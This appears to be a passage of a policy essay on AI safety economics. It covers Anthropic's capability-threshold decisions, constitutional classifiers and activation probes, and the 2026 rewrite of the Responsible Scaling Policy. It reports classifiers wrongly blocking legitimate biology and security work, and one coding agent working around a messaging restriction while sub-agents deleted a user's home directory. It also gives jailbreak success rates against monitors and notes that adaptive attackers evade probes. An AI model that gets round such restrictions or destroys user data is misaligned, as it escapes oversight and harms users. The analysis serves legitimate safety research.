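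The drawbacks of safeguards probably differ between the two fields. Relatively few customers need detailed help with dangerous viruses, but many programmers look for security flaws to fix them, and their requests can look like an attacker's. A cybersecurity safeguard may therefore turn away more legitimate users, which raises S and makes a precautionary rating harder to justify on that basis alone.

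### When the next level is too expensive

The last two rows of the table show where the rule runs into difficulty. If the safeguard costs 40 instead of 4, the developer should protect without testing only if q is above 95%. Testing first is sensible then, but the developer has a strong reason to want a negative result. If interpreting the evidence generously reduces the chance of a positive finding from 0.6 to 0.3, the developer saves an expected 1.2 when S is 4, and 12 when S is 40. If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, a positive finding means the developer can't launch until someone works out how.

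Even an honest developer will naturally look harder for reasons to doubt an alarming result than a reassuring one, and when the tests are inconclusive, it will find plenty.

Anthropic could launch Opus 4 under ASL-3 only after ruling out the need for ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The policy in force at the launch did not publicly define ASL-4. However, Anthropic had set the capability thresholds that would require further protections, and said it had tested Opus 4 against them.

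Defining the dangerous capability is more urgent than working out the safeguards, because without a definition nobody can say whether a model has reached the threshold. But a developer that hasn't worked out the next set of safeguards can't know how long they would take to build, and may find out only once it has a finished model that needs them. Anthropic had avoided this problem at the level below by starting on ASL-3 after Sonnet 3.7.

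### Opus 4.6 and the end of useful tests

Anthropic faced a harder judgement in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. A model would cross one of the company's thresholds for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests for this ability that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule it out. The company relied partly on a small survey of its own staff instead, and concluded that the model could not replace such a researcher.

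Employees who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. For example, a model can solve a well-defined problem in an hour and still be unable to manage a project for a week. But these employees work for the company that wants to launch the model, and they may disagree about what it means to replace a colleague.

Surveying only a few employees adds to the uncertainty. If a company asked 15 people and none of them thought the model could do the job, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 18% of similar staff think it can. The survey would also measure only opinion. If one employee had found a way to make the model do the job, that would be better evidence than the opinions of 14 who hadn't tried.

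Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to supplement such assessments with a sabotage risk report for each later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports examine how likely a model is to cause harm by undermining the company's work. Anthropic published one for Opus 4.6.

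As with the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic took a precaution without settling whether it was required. If the model had crossed the AI-research threshold, Anthropic would have needed to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own aims. The sabotage report served much the same purpose, and Anthropic could produce it without resolving the threshold question because a report takes far less work than a new security system. The survey's weakness therefore mattered less than it would have if a positive result had stopped the launch.

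The tests still lagged behind the models in summer 2026. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reviewed the system card for Opus 5, released in July, and complained that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated and they're going on vibes", with no sign of a fix. Anthropic had by then changed the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both the automation of AI research and the development of novel weapons.

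### What Anthropic concluded about Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September 2026. Anthropic argues in its *System Card* (2026) that the model is far from substituting for research scientists and engineers. The company also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development that it could attribute to AI. Measuring the speed of actual work is better than asking staff to imagine a replacement, since it covers the whole job. But the company has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI, and the threshold is high enough that a sustained increase of 80% would not meet it.

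Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its finding. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. It looked at whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR's agreement is useful, but METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so it didn't check the determination itself.

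Anthropic applies two thresholds for biology and chemistry. CB-1 covers known weapons and is close to the threshold at issue with Opus 4. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, mostly because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that the company had rated the same way.

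The case for CB-1 still rests on caution. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Yet on a test of designing DNA that could evade commercial screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that much about real biology can be inferred from this test.

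More than a year after Opus 4's release, Anthropic had therefore kept its precaution without proving that it was necessary. When the corresponding safeguards are already in place, Anthropic may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the terms of the rule, it avoids incurring E for each new model. The disadvantage is that nobody learns whether the safeguards are still worth keeping, given the inconvenience they cause biologists.

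Anthropic argues against CB-2 by pointing to weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, several of which Opus 5.5 did not improve on. Expert red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced novel ideas and that its first plans were too optimistic. It also made mistakes, such as scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, which knowledgeable users caught but others carried forward. This is a good argument, because users still need an expert if only an expert can catch the model's errors.

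The ratings behind it come from few people. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's, the biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Three opinions that far apart are weak evidence about chemical weapons.

One exercise, however, suggests that models can already replace some specialised knowledge, if not yet that of a world leader. Anthropic had five biologists with doctorates each work with a specialist in language models for 16 hours on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher than the three without one, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine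 participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise was small and concerned defending a crop.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It criticises Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for not asking third parties to check the conclusion. It also suggests that one automated test understated the model's ability, because people attempting the same task had an estimated two to ten times the resources. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design, which had worked on the crop exercise, among the external evaluators for that model. This answers part of the criticism, but an outside group that runs an exercise does not necessarily assess the company's overall conclusion.

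Anthropic had also made CB-2 harder to reach. An earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that under the newer wording, only replacing scarce expertise counts. He noted that Anthropic called this a revision in the policy and a clarification in the system card. Narrowing a threshold can be reasonable if a lack of expertise is the main obstacle, but he doubts that it is the only one. A model that saved a competent team two years of work without replacing scarce expertise might be very dangerous and still fall below the new threshold.

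Anthropic did not rely on the CB-2 finding alone and gave Opus 5.5 the expanded safeguards it had introduced for its Fable models, which also restrict biology research with both peaceful and harmful uses. As with Opus 4, it added protection without a finding that the model had crossed the relevant line, and it could do so because the protection was ready and affordable. These safeguards still limit what customers can do. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company reduced the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many of them were harmless. After the change, virologists and toxicologists still could not use the model for much of the work it could help them with.

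## Classifiers that block dangerous requests, and how their price fell

The classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 had only recently become practical. An early prototype had refused almost half of users' requests, and the improved version that Anthropic described in January 2025 still added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model. A year later, the company reported that a stronger version added about 1%. Besides choosing among safeguards at their current prices, as in the budget account, Anthropic spent research time lowering one of those prices.

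### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives an example in which Claude may provide recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned such rules into a filter. They had a model without refusal training write requests in every category the rules cover, along with harmful and harmless answers. They multiplied these examples by translating and rephrasing them, added harmless requests from contractors, and trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. As the model writes, the answer classifier repeatedly estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops it if the estimate passes a set limit. To cover a new danger, the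 developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases. Without rules about permitted subjects, the classifiers refuse too much.

Anthropic tested the prototype with a bug bounty. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a method that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour on the researchers' central estimate of 4,720 hours. The hourly cost was low because bounties mostly reward success, not time spent.

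But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold a product that used it. The researchers then built smaller classifiers, described many more harmless subjects and reset the limits. This version added 23.7% to the computing cost and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

These often-quoted figures come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the impractical prototype. The practical version covered only chemical weapons and was tested with automated attacks. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider range of weapons in the bounty, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. In February 2025, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a classifier-protected model, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

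Anthropic reported that the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals wasn't statistically significant. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations the researchers measured. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on people who ask them.

An imperfect filter can still be very useful if an attacker needs many answers. If a weapon requires detailed answers to ten questions, and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the attacker will get all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues present a similar calculation, only as an illustration, using the 60% success rate of their most successful red-teamer. The independence assumption is doubtful, because a universal jailbreak that works on one question will probably work on the next.

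### How two stages save money

Classifiers can work in stages, like the monitoring in Anthropic's 2024 plan. A cheap detector reads everything and passes a fraction *p* of the traffic to a costly one, which decides what to block. If the cheap detector adds *c₁* to the cost of running the model, and the costly one would add *c₂* if it read everything, then:

overhead = *c₁* + *p* × *c₂*

Suppose the first detector adds 0.1% overhead and the second would add 24% (close to the figure for Anthropic's 2025 system) if it checked all traffic. If the first detector sends only 5% of traffic to the second, the total overhead is 0.1% + 0.05 × 24% = 1.3%.

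| Traffic passed to the costly classifier | Total overhead |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.34% |
| 5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 24.1% |

The saving comes with more missed cases, because both stages have to flag a dangerous exchange for the pair to catch it. If each stage catches 95% of dangerous exchanges and their errors are independent, the pair catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The share that gets through almost doubles, from 5% to nearly 10%. Independent errors help when either of two safeguards can stop a failure, but here they are close to the worst case. If both stages missed exactly the same exchanges, the pair would still catch 95%.

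A developer can recover most of the loss by making the first stage flag more requests. If sending 20% of traffic to the second stage raised the first stage's catch rate to 99%, the pair would catch 94% at an overhead of 4.9%. The first stage can raise many false alarms because users don't notice them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares flagging a request for the second stage to referring it to a manager instead of turning the customer away.

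Two stages can also reduce refusals. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those, users see a refusal in only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. That 1% is harder to achieve than it sounds, though, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are the ones that look most like dangerous ones.

### From a quarter of the cost to about 1%

Anthropic first increased the compute its classifiers needed, then reduced it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by replacing the separate checks on requests and answers with an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with the request. Red-teamers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the compute required rose by 50%.

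The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It cost about a third as much to run and passed about 10% of traffic on to the main classifier. If the main classifier costs 1 unit, the formula gives 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage, which reads all the traffic, accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

They replaced that part with an activation probe, a small detector that reads the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Since the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, the unit of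 text that a model processes. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The combined score works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

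| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Some of the saving came from a newer classifier model and more efficient software, which cut the cost of the exchange classifier by two-thirds before the researchers added a first stage.

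Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if it protected Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. Opus 4 was a large model and expensive to run. The second-stage classifier costs about the same whichever model it protects, so the percentage overhead would be higher for a small model.

The fall in refusals is less certain than the fall in cost. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first number is the rise in refusals in a small sample of conversations, and the second is the share of real queries the new system flagged over a month. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, refusals fall only from 0.073% with the older design to 0.050% with the new one, a drop of about a third. The two-stage system without a probe had an even lower refusal rate.

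The evidence that the final system is more robust is also weaker than the table suggests. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on it, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. At the older rate, they would have expected to find 3.7, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably at least as strong as the old one, which is impressive at less than a twentieth of the cost, but one discovery is too few to show how much stronger it is.

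### Probes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind uses activation probes in public versions of Gemini to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every request with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service.

In their two-stage design, the probe decides the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases and refers the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small language model. This made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since a probe costs almost nothing, that figure implies that it referred only about 2% of requests. Referring 8% reduced the errors further. The error ranges overlap for most of the designs, so it is unclear which is most accurate, but the difference in cost is far too large to be measurement error.

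Probes still take skilled work to build. Training one on very long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers designed probes that could train on short inputs and still handle long ones. The choice of design mattered much more than repeating the training and keeping the best result.

A developer also has to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues treated a one-percentage-point rise in the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests as ten times as bad as a one-point rise in the rate of missed attacks. Ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so this weighting can still treat each missed attack as far worse than each false alarm. If 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, then for every 100,000 requests, a one-point rise in false alarms adds about 1,000 wrongly flagged requests, while a one-point rise in missed attacks adds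 an average of 0.01 missed attacks. The weighting then treats a single missed attack as 10,000 times as bad as a single false alarm.

They gave false alarms on harmless questions about computer security 25 times less weight than false alarms on ordinary requests. The choice is understandable because these questions are hard to tell from attacks. Flash wrongly flagged 14% of them, and the main probe about 7%. But it means that security professionals and students will have harmless questions flagged more often than other users.

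Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. A developer that adopts probes because they are cheap therefore still needs other safeguards against such attackers.

### The price that users pay

By 2026 the main drawback of Anthropic's classifiers was that they also blocked legitimate work. When the company launched Claude Fable 5, it knew its filter would stop many legitimate biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic and a wide filter let it release the model for other purposes.

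A wide filter can therefore save time. A developer that can't yet separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology can block most requests about either, launch, and refine the filter later, as Anthropic did that August. This is safer than launching with a filter that is too narrow, but it makes biologists wait for a product that other customers already have.

Published figures on how often Fable 5 blocked requests differ widely because they measure different things. According to an early Anthropic figure cited by Tech Jack Solutions, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw them intervene on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

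None of these figures is directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in Anthropic's earlier study. If each session contains 20 requests, and each request has the same independent chance of triggering the classifiers, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests, which is still about five times the earlier rate. An average across all users also doesn't show the effect on a virologist whose questions are nearly all blocked.

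Anthropic reduces the disruption to users by passing many blocked requests to a less capable model, which can often answer them. But on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block.

The same classifiers screen for cyberattacks, dangerous biology, frontier language model development, and distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's answers. One reason to prevent distillation is safety, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but doing so also protects Anthropic from competitors. Once a company runs a system that checks every request, adding another forbidden subject takes little extra computing power, but each addition inconveniences users further.

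### Adoption, and the threats a filter can miss

Classifiers now add only about 1% to computing, so computing cost is no longer a good reason for a large developer to do without them. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for running language models, summarises how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen their traffic, and adds that openly available filters follow the same pattern. OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but the first only checks whether a conversation is about biology. Probes can be built for open models too. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a staged detector for Google's open Gemma 3 that was about as accurate as the full detector while using a fraction of the computing.

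It is harder to tell which other developers, such as xAI, Meta, Mistral or the Chinese companies, release models without comparable protection. A company may screen traffic without saying so, and a published description of a filter doesn't prove that it runs on every product. When people can download a model, its developer can supply a classifier but can't make them run it, however cheap it becomes.

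Cheap filters may also lead developers to focus on the dangers that filters handle well. A classifier needs a rule for what a dangerous request or answer looks like, and that rule is easier to write for chemical weapons than for the slow growth of a user's delusion. Classifiers for dangers like chemical weapons also produce figures that look good in a system card.

Even in biology, some threats need slower investigation. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes another application, about the family of viruses that includes smallpox, which Anthropic missed at first and then found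 through the account behind it. Vaccine researchers often use the same methods as people who want to make a virus more dangerous, so an investigator has to find out who is asking and why.

The savings from a cheaper classifier could help pay for such investigations. A developer that was willing to spend 24% of its running costs on safety, and now needs only 1.3% for classifiers, could afford monitoring like OpenAI's new system for its models' actions, which costs about 20%, and still have money left. But a developer looking for the cheapest adequate option would keep the savings. OpenAI's decision to pay for the monitoring is some evidence that a company will buy an expensive safeguard when no cheap one exists, though it did so only after a serious incident.

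### Concentrating protection on the riskiest tasks

By the same arithmetic, if catastrophic risk is concentrated in fewer than 1% of tasks, a company could reserve its most expensive safeguards for those. For example, it could use slower, more heavily vetted AI agents to work on training new models, and ordinary agents to fix a shop's website. People often object that a company with very expensive safeguards would lose customers to less careful rivals, but this assumes that the company applies them to every task.

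Whether this is affordable depends on what share of tasks is risky. If all tasks initially cost the same, making 0.1% of them 100 times as expensive raises the total bill by about 10%, while doing so for 1% roughly doubles it. If 1% of tasks are risky, a company that wants to keep the increase near 10% can make them only about ten times as expensive.

The company also has to recognise the risky tasks in advance. Suppose it identifies tasks that carry 95% of the risk, and its expensive protection removes 99% of the risk from those. About 6% of the original risk remains, most of it in tasks the company wrongly treated as ordinary. Better protection for the selected tasks would achieve little, so the company should spend its next dollar on identifying risky tasks more accurately.

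One way to make the choice easier is to limit dangerous powers to a few people or agents. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having everyone else submit requests. An AI developer could similarly let only a small, closely watched group of agents change its security systems. This seems more promising than guessing the danger of every task from its description, but it would slow work that now passes freely between agents.

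Teams that build AI agents for software engineering are sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might limit performance, even when they recognise the risks, according to interviewees in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The study included interviews with 20 people from 12 organisations who build these agents, followed by a survey of 80 others. One interviewee said, "Everyone knows it is dangerous, but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed."

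Their examples suggest that the risks were real. One agent spent nearly an hour getting around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another system, thousands of sub-agents lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

The same teams also tended to try the cheapest way of adapting a model first and moved to more expensive ones only if it failed. Trying options in order of cost resembles what Simon called satisficing. Some teams found it too expensive to repeat a full evaluation after every code change, so they used representative samples of tasks and smaller models instead.

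The study can't show how common the reluctance is, because 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies and all of them described their own work. Building a coding agent is also different from deciding whether to release a frontier model. The study does show that these teams worried about what a safeguard would stop their agents from doing, and cheaper classifiers don't remove that worry. Lyu and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's permissions, isolating it from other systems and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, an approach that about 81% of survey respondents rated effective. These limits need little computing power, but an agent that has to wait for approval finishes fewer tasks in a day.

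## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal in 2026

Cheaper classifiers don't help with a danger for which nobody has yet built a good enough safeguard. Anthropic originally planned to pause training in that situation. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In February 2026 the company withdrew the pledge, arguing that pausing while other developers carried on could leave the world less safe.

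### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, and if safeguards were late, Anthropic had to delay training or deployment.

The pledge was less binding than many people thought. Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, and it had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, makes this point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

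Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's introduction to the policies included an escape clause that let a developer continue if it thought its rivals posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. According to Karnofsky, a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to give lawmakers something to build on.

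### Why Anthropic gave it up

Explaining the change, Jared Kaplan told TIME on 24 February 2026 that the company hadn't felt that it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Issuepedia, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement for withdrawing the pledge. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, as with Claude Opus 4, and it couldn't use such unclear evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Third, one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the best-equipped state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national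 security agencies.

Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. Openly withdrawing a promise is better than redefining its terms to make it easy to keep, because outsiders can see what has changed.

Karnofsky adds that the pledge had begun working badly inside the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. That goal was too remote to create the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3. He also felt that the company's risk assessments were under pressure that could distort them.

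We would expect that pressure from the earlier comparison of cheap and expensive safeguards. It also means the pledge was becoming harder to keep just when its supporters most wanted it to hold.

The change looks partly like learning and partly like drift by Barkett and colleagues' test. Anthropic had learned that its tests were less conclusive, and the required security harder to achieve, than it had expected, but it also cited its competitors and made the rules more permissive. Karnofsky mainly describes the change as correcting design flaws, and says the lack of regulation wasn't recent news. In Simon's terms, Anthropic lowered its aspiration level after failing to find an option that met it.

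### What version 3.0 contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
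| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with RAND level 4 security |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that they won't make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated AI research | Ambitious security research, central records of AI development, more thorough testing | Protection against states and the company's own insiders, including its chief executive |

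For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation itself. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk, and does not guarantee that the result will be safe. Anthropic describes the recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anything less is therefore insufficient by Anthropic's own account, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

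The company also promised to publish its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and to grade its progress in public. The goals are not hard commitments, and some are much more demanding than others. One was to launch "moonshot" security research projects, which Anthropic reported doing by 2 April, less than six weeks after the new policy took effect. Launching a project doesn't by itself improve security, however. Anthropic then set more detailed goals for the projects.

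A better example is Anthropic's goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounties. This suggests that a public target can still speed up safety work without the threat of a pause, at least when the work is achievable.

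The Risk Reports partly replaced the pledge by requiring Anthropic to justify going ahead. But version 3.0 of the policy required an outside review only if a report covered a "highly capable" model and left out information readers would need to judge the risk. No model met the first condition when the policy took effect, although Anthropic was already running trial reviews. In April, the company also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review.

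These reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. They have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for them before it decides, so the review can't stop a launch, though it can embarrass the company.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as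 good.

A third clause applies when a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These clauses don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor can't show that its models are safe. The old pledge did cover that situation, which is probably the most likely one. The second clause is also hard to trigger because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor. If each of three competitors had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all three would meet it only 51% of the time. With five competitors, this falls to 33%. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could also wait for the others to become safe first.

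Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also defines "highly capable" narrowly, to cover only models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model that made biological weapons much easier to build would therefore not trigger either promise to delay unless it also crossed that threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached it. In July 2026 the company specified that a doubling in the pace of AI progress counts only if progress actually speeds up, not if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

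Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. In April, after readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, the company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and in November it postponed early training of its next model by six weeks. But the April wording leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

OpenAI had already said in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this clause may change.

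The OpenAI clause has a clearer trigger, because outsiders can usually see that a rival has released a model. Anthropic's promises depend on forecasts of what rivals will soon develop and on evidence about their unreleased models. Still, both companies let competitors influence their standards, and a company that wants to relax its rules has a reason to be pessimistic about its rivals' safeguards.

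### Testing the argument with two firms

Suppose two firms are developing similar models, and a disaster would cost each of them 1,000. The chance of a disaster is 10% if neither pauses, 9% if one does and 4% if both do. Pausing alone costs a firm 30 because it loses customers to its rival, while pausing together costs each firm 10. A firm that continues while its rival pauses gains *m* from the larger market.

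| | Rival pauses | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm pauses** | −40 − 10 = −50 | −90 − 30 = −120 |
| **Firm proceeds** | *m* − 90 | −100 |

If the rival proceeds, the firm gets −120 by pausing and −100 by proceeding, so it should proceed too, which is Kaplan's point. If the rival pauses, the firm gets −50 by pausing and *m* − 90 by proceeding, so it should pause as long as *m* is below 40.

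If *m* is below 40, both firms are content to pause as long as each trusts the other to do the same. They need assurance, for example from outside inspectors who can confirm that a training run has stopped. The greater the temptation to cheat, the more trust they need. A firm should pause if it thinks its rival's chance of pausing is above 20/(60 − *m*), which is 33% if *m* is 0, 50% if *m* is 20 and 67% if *m* is 30.

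If *m* is above 40, a firm does better by proceeding even when it is certain its rival will pause, so somebody has to enforce the pause. When *m* is 60, for example, the firm gets −30 by proceeding and −50 by pausing. A penalty of more than 20 for proceeding would then make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that third parties governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its industry recommendations.

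In this example, a firm that pauses alone still benefits its rival and the public, because it reduces the chance of disaster from 10% to 9%. Only the firm that pauses loses out, since it gives up 30 to reduce its own expected loss by 10. If it also cared about other people's losses and valued avoiding the disaster at more than 3,000, it should pause alone.

A company founded to reduce the risks of AI would presumably value avoiding a catastrophe at far more than three times its own loss. Anthropic therefore has to make the stronger claim that pausing alone could increase the danger. It argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In the example, this claim would require the chance of disaster after a lone pause to be above 10% instead of 9%.

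That could happen if a leading company's research makes everyone's models safer. But a company that stopped training stronger models could still study its existing ones and publish its methods. It would gradually lose revenue, staff and access to the most advanced systems. A pause of years would therefore damage its research much more than a pause of weeks, so Anthropic's argument is weaker against short pauses.

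### Racing and risk compensation

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gives some support to Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead. It models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety precautions from 0 to 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of precautions is the probability of avoiding disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

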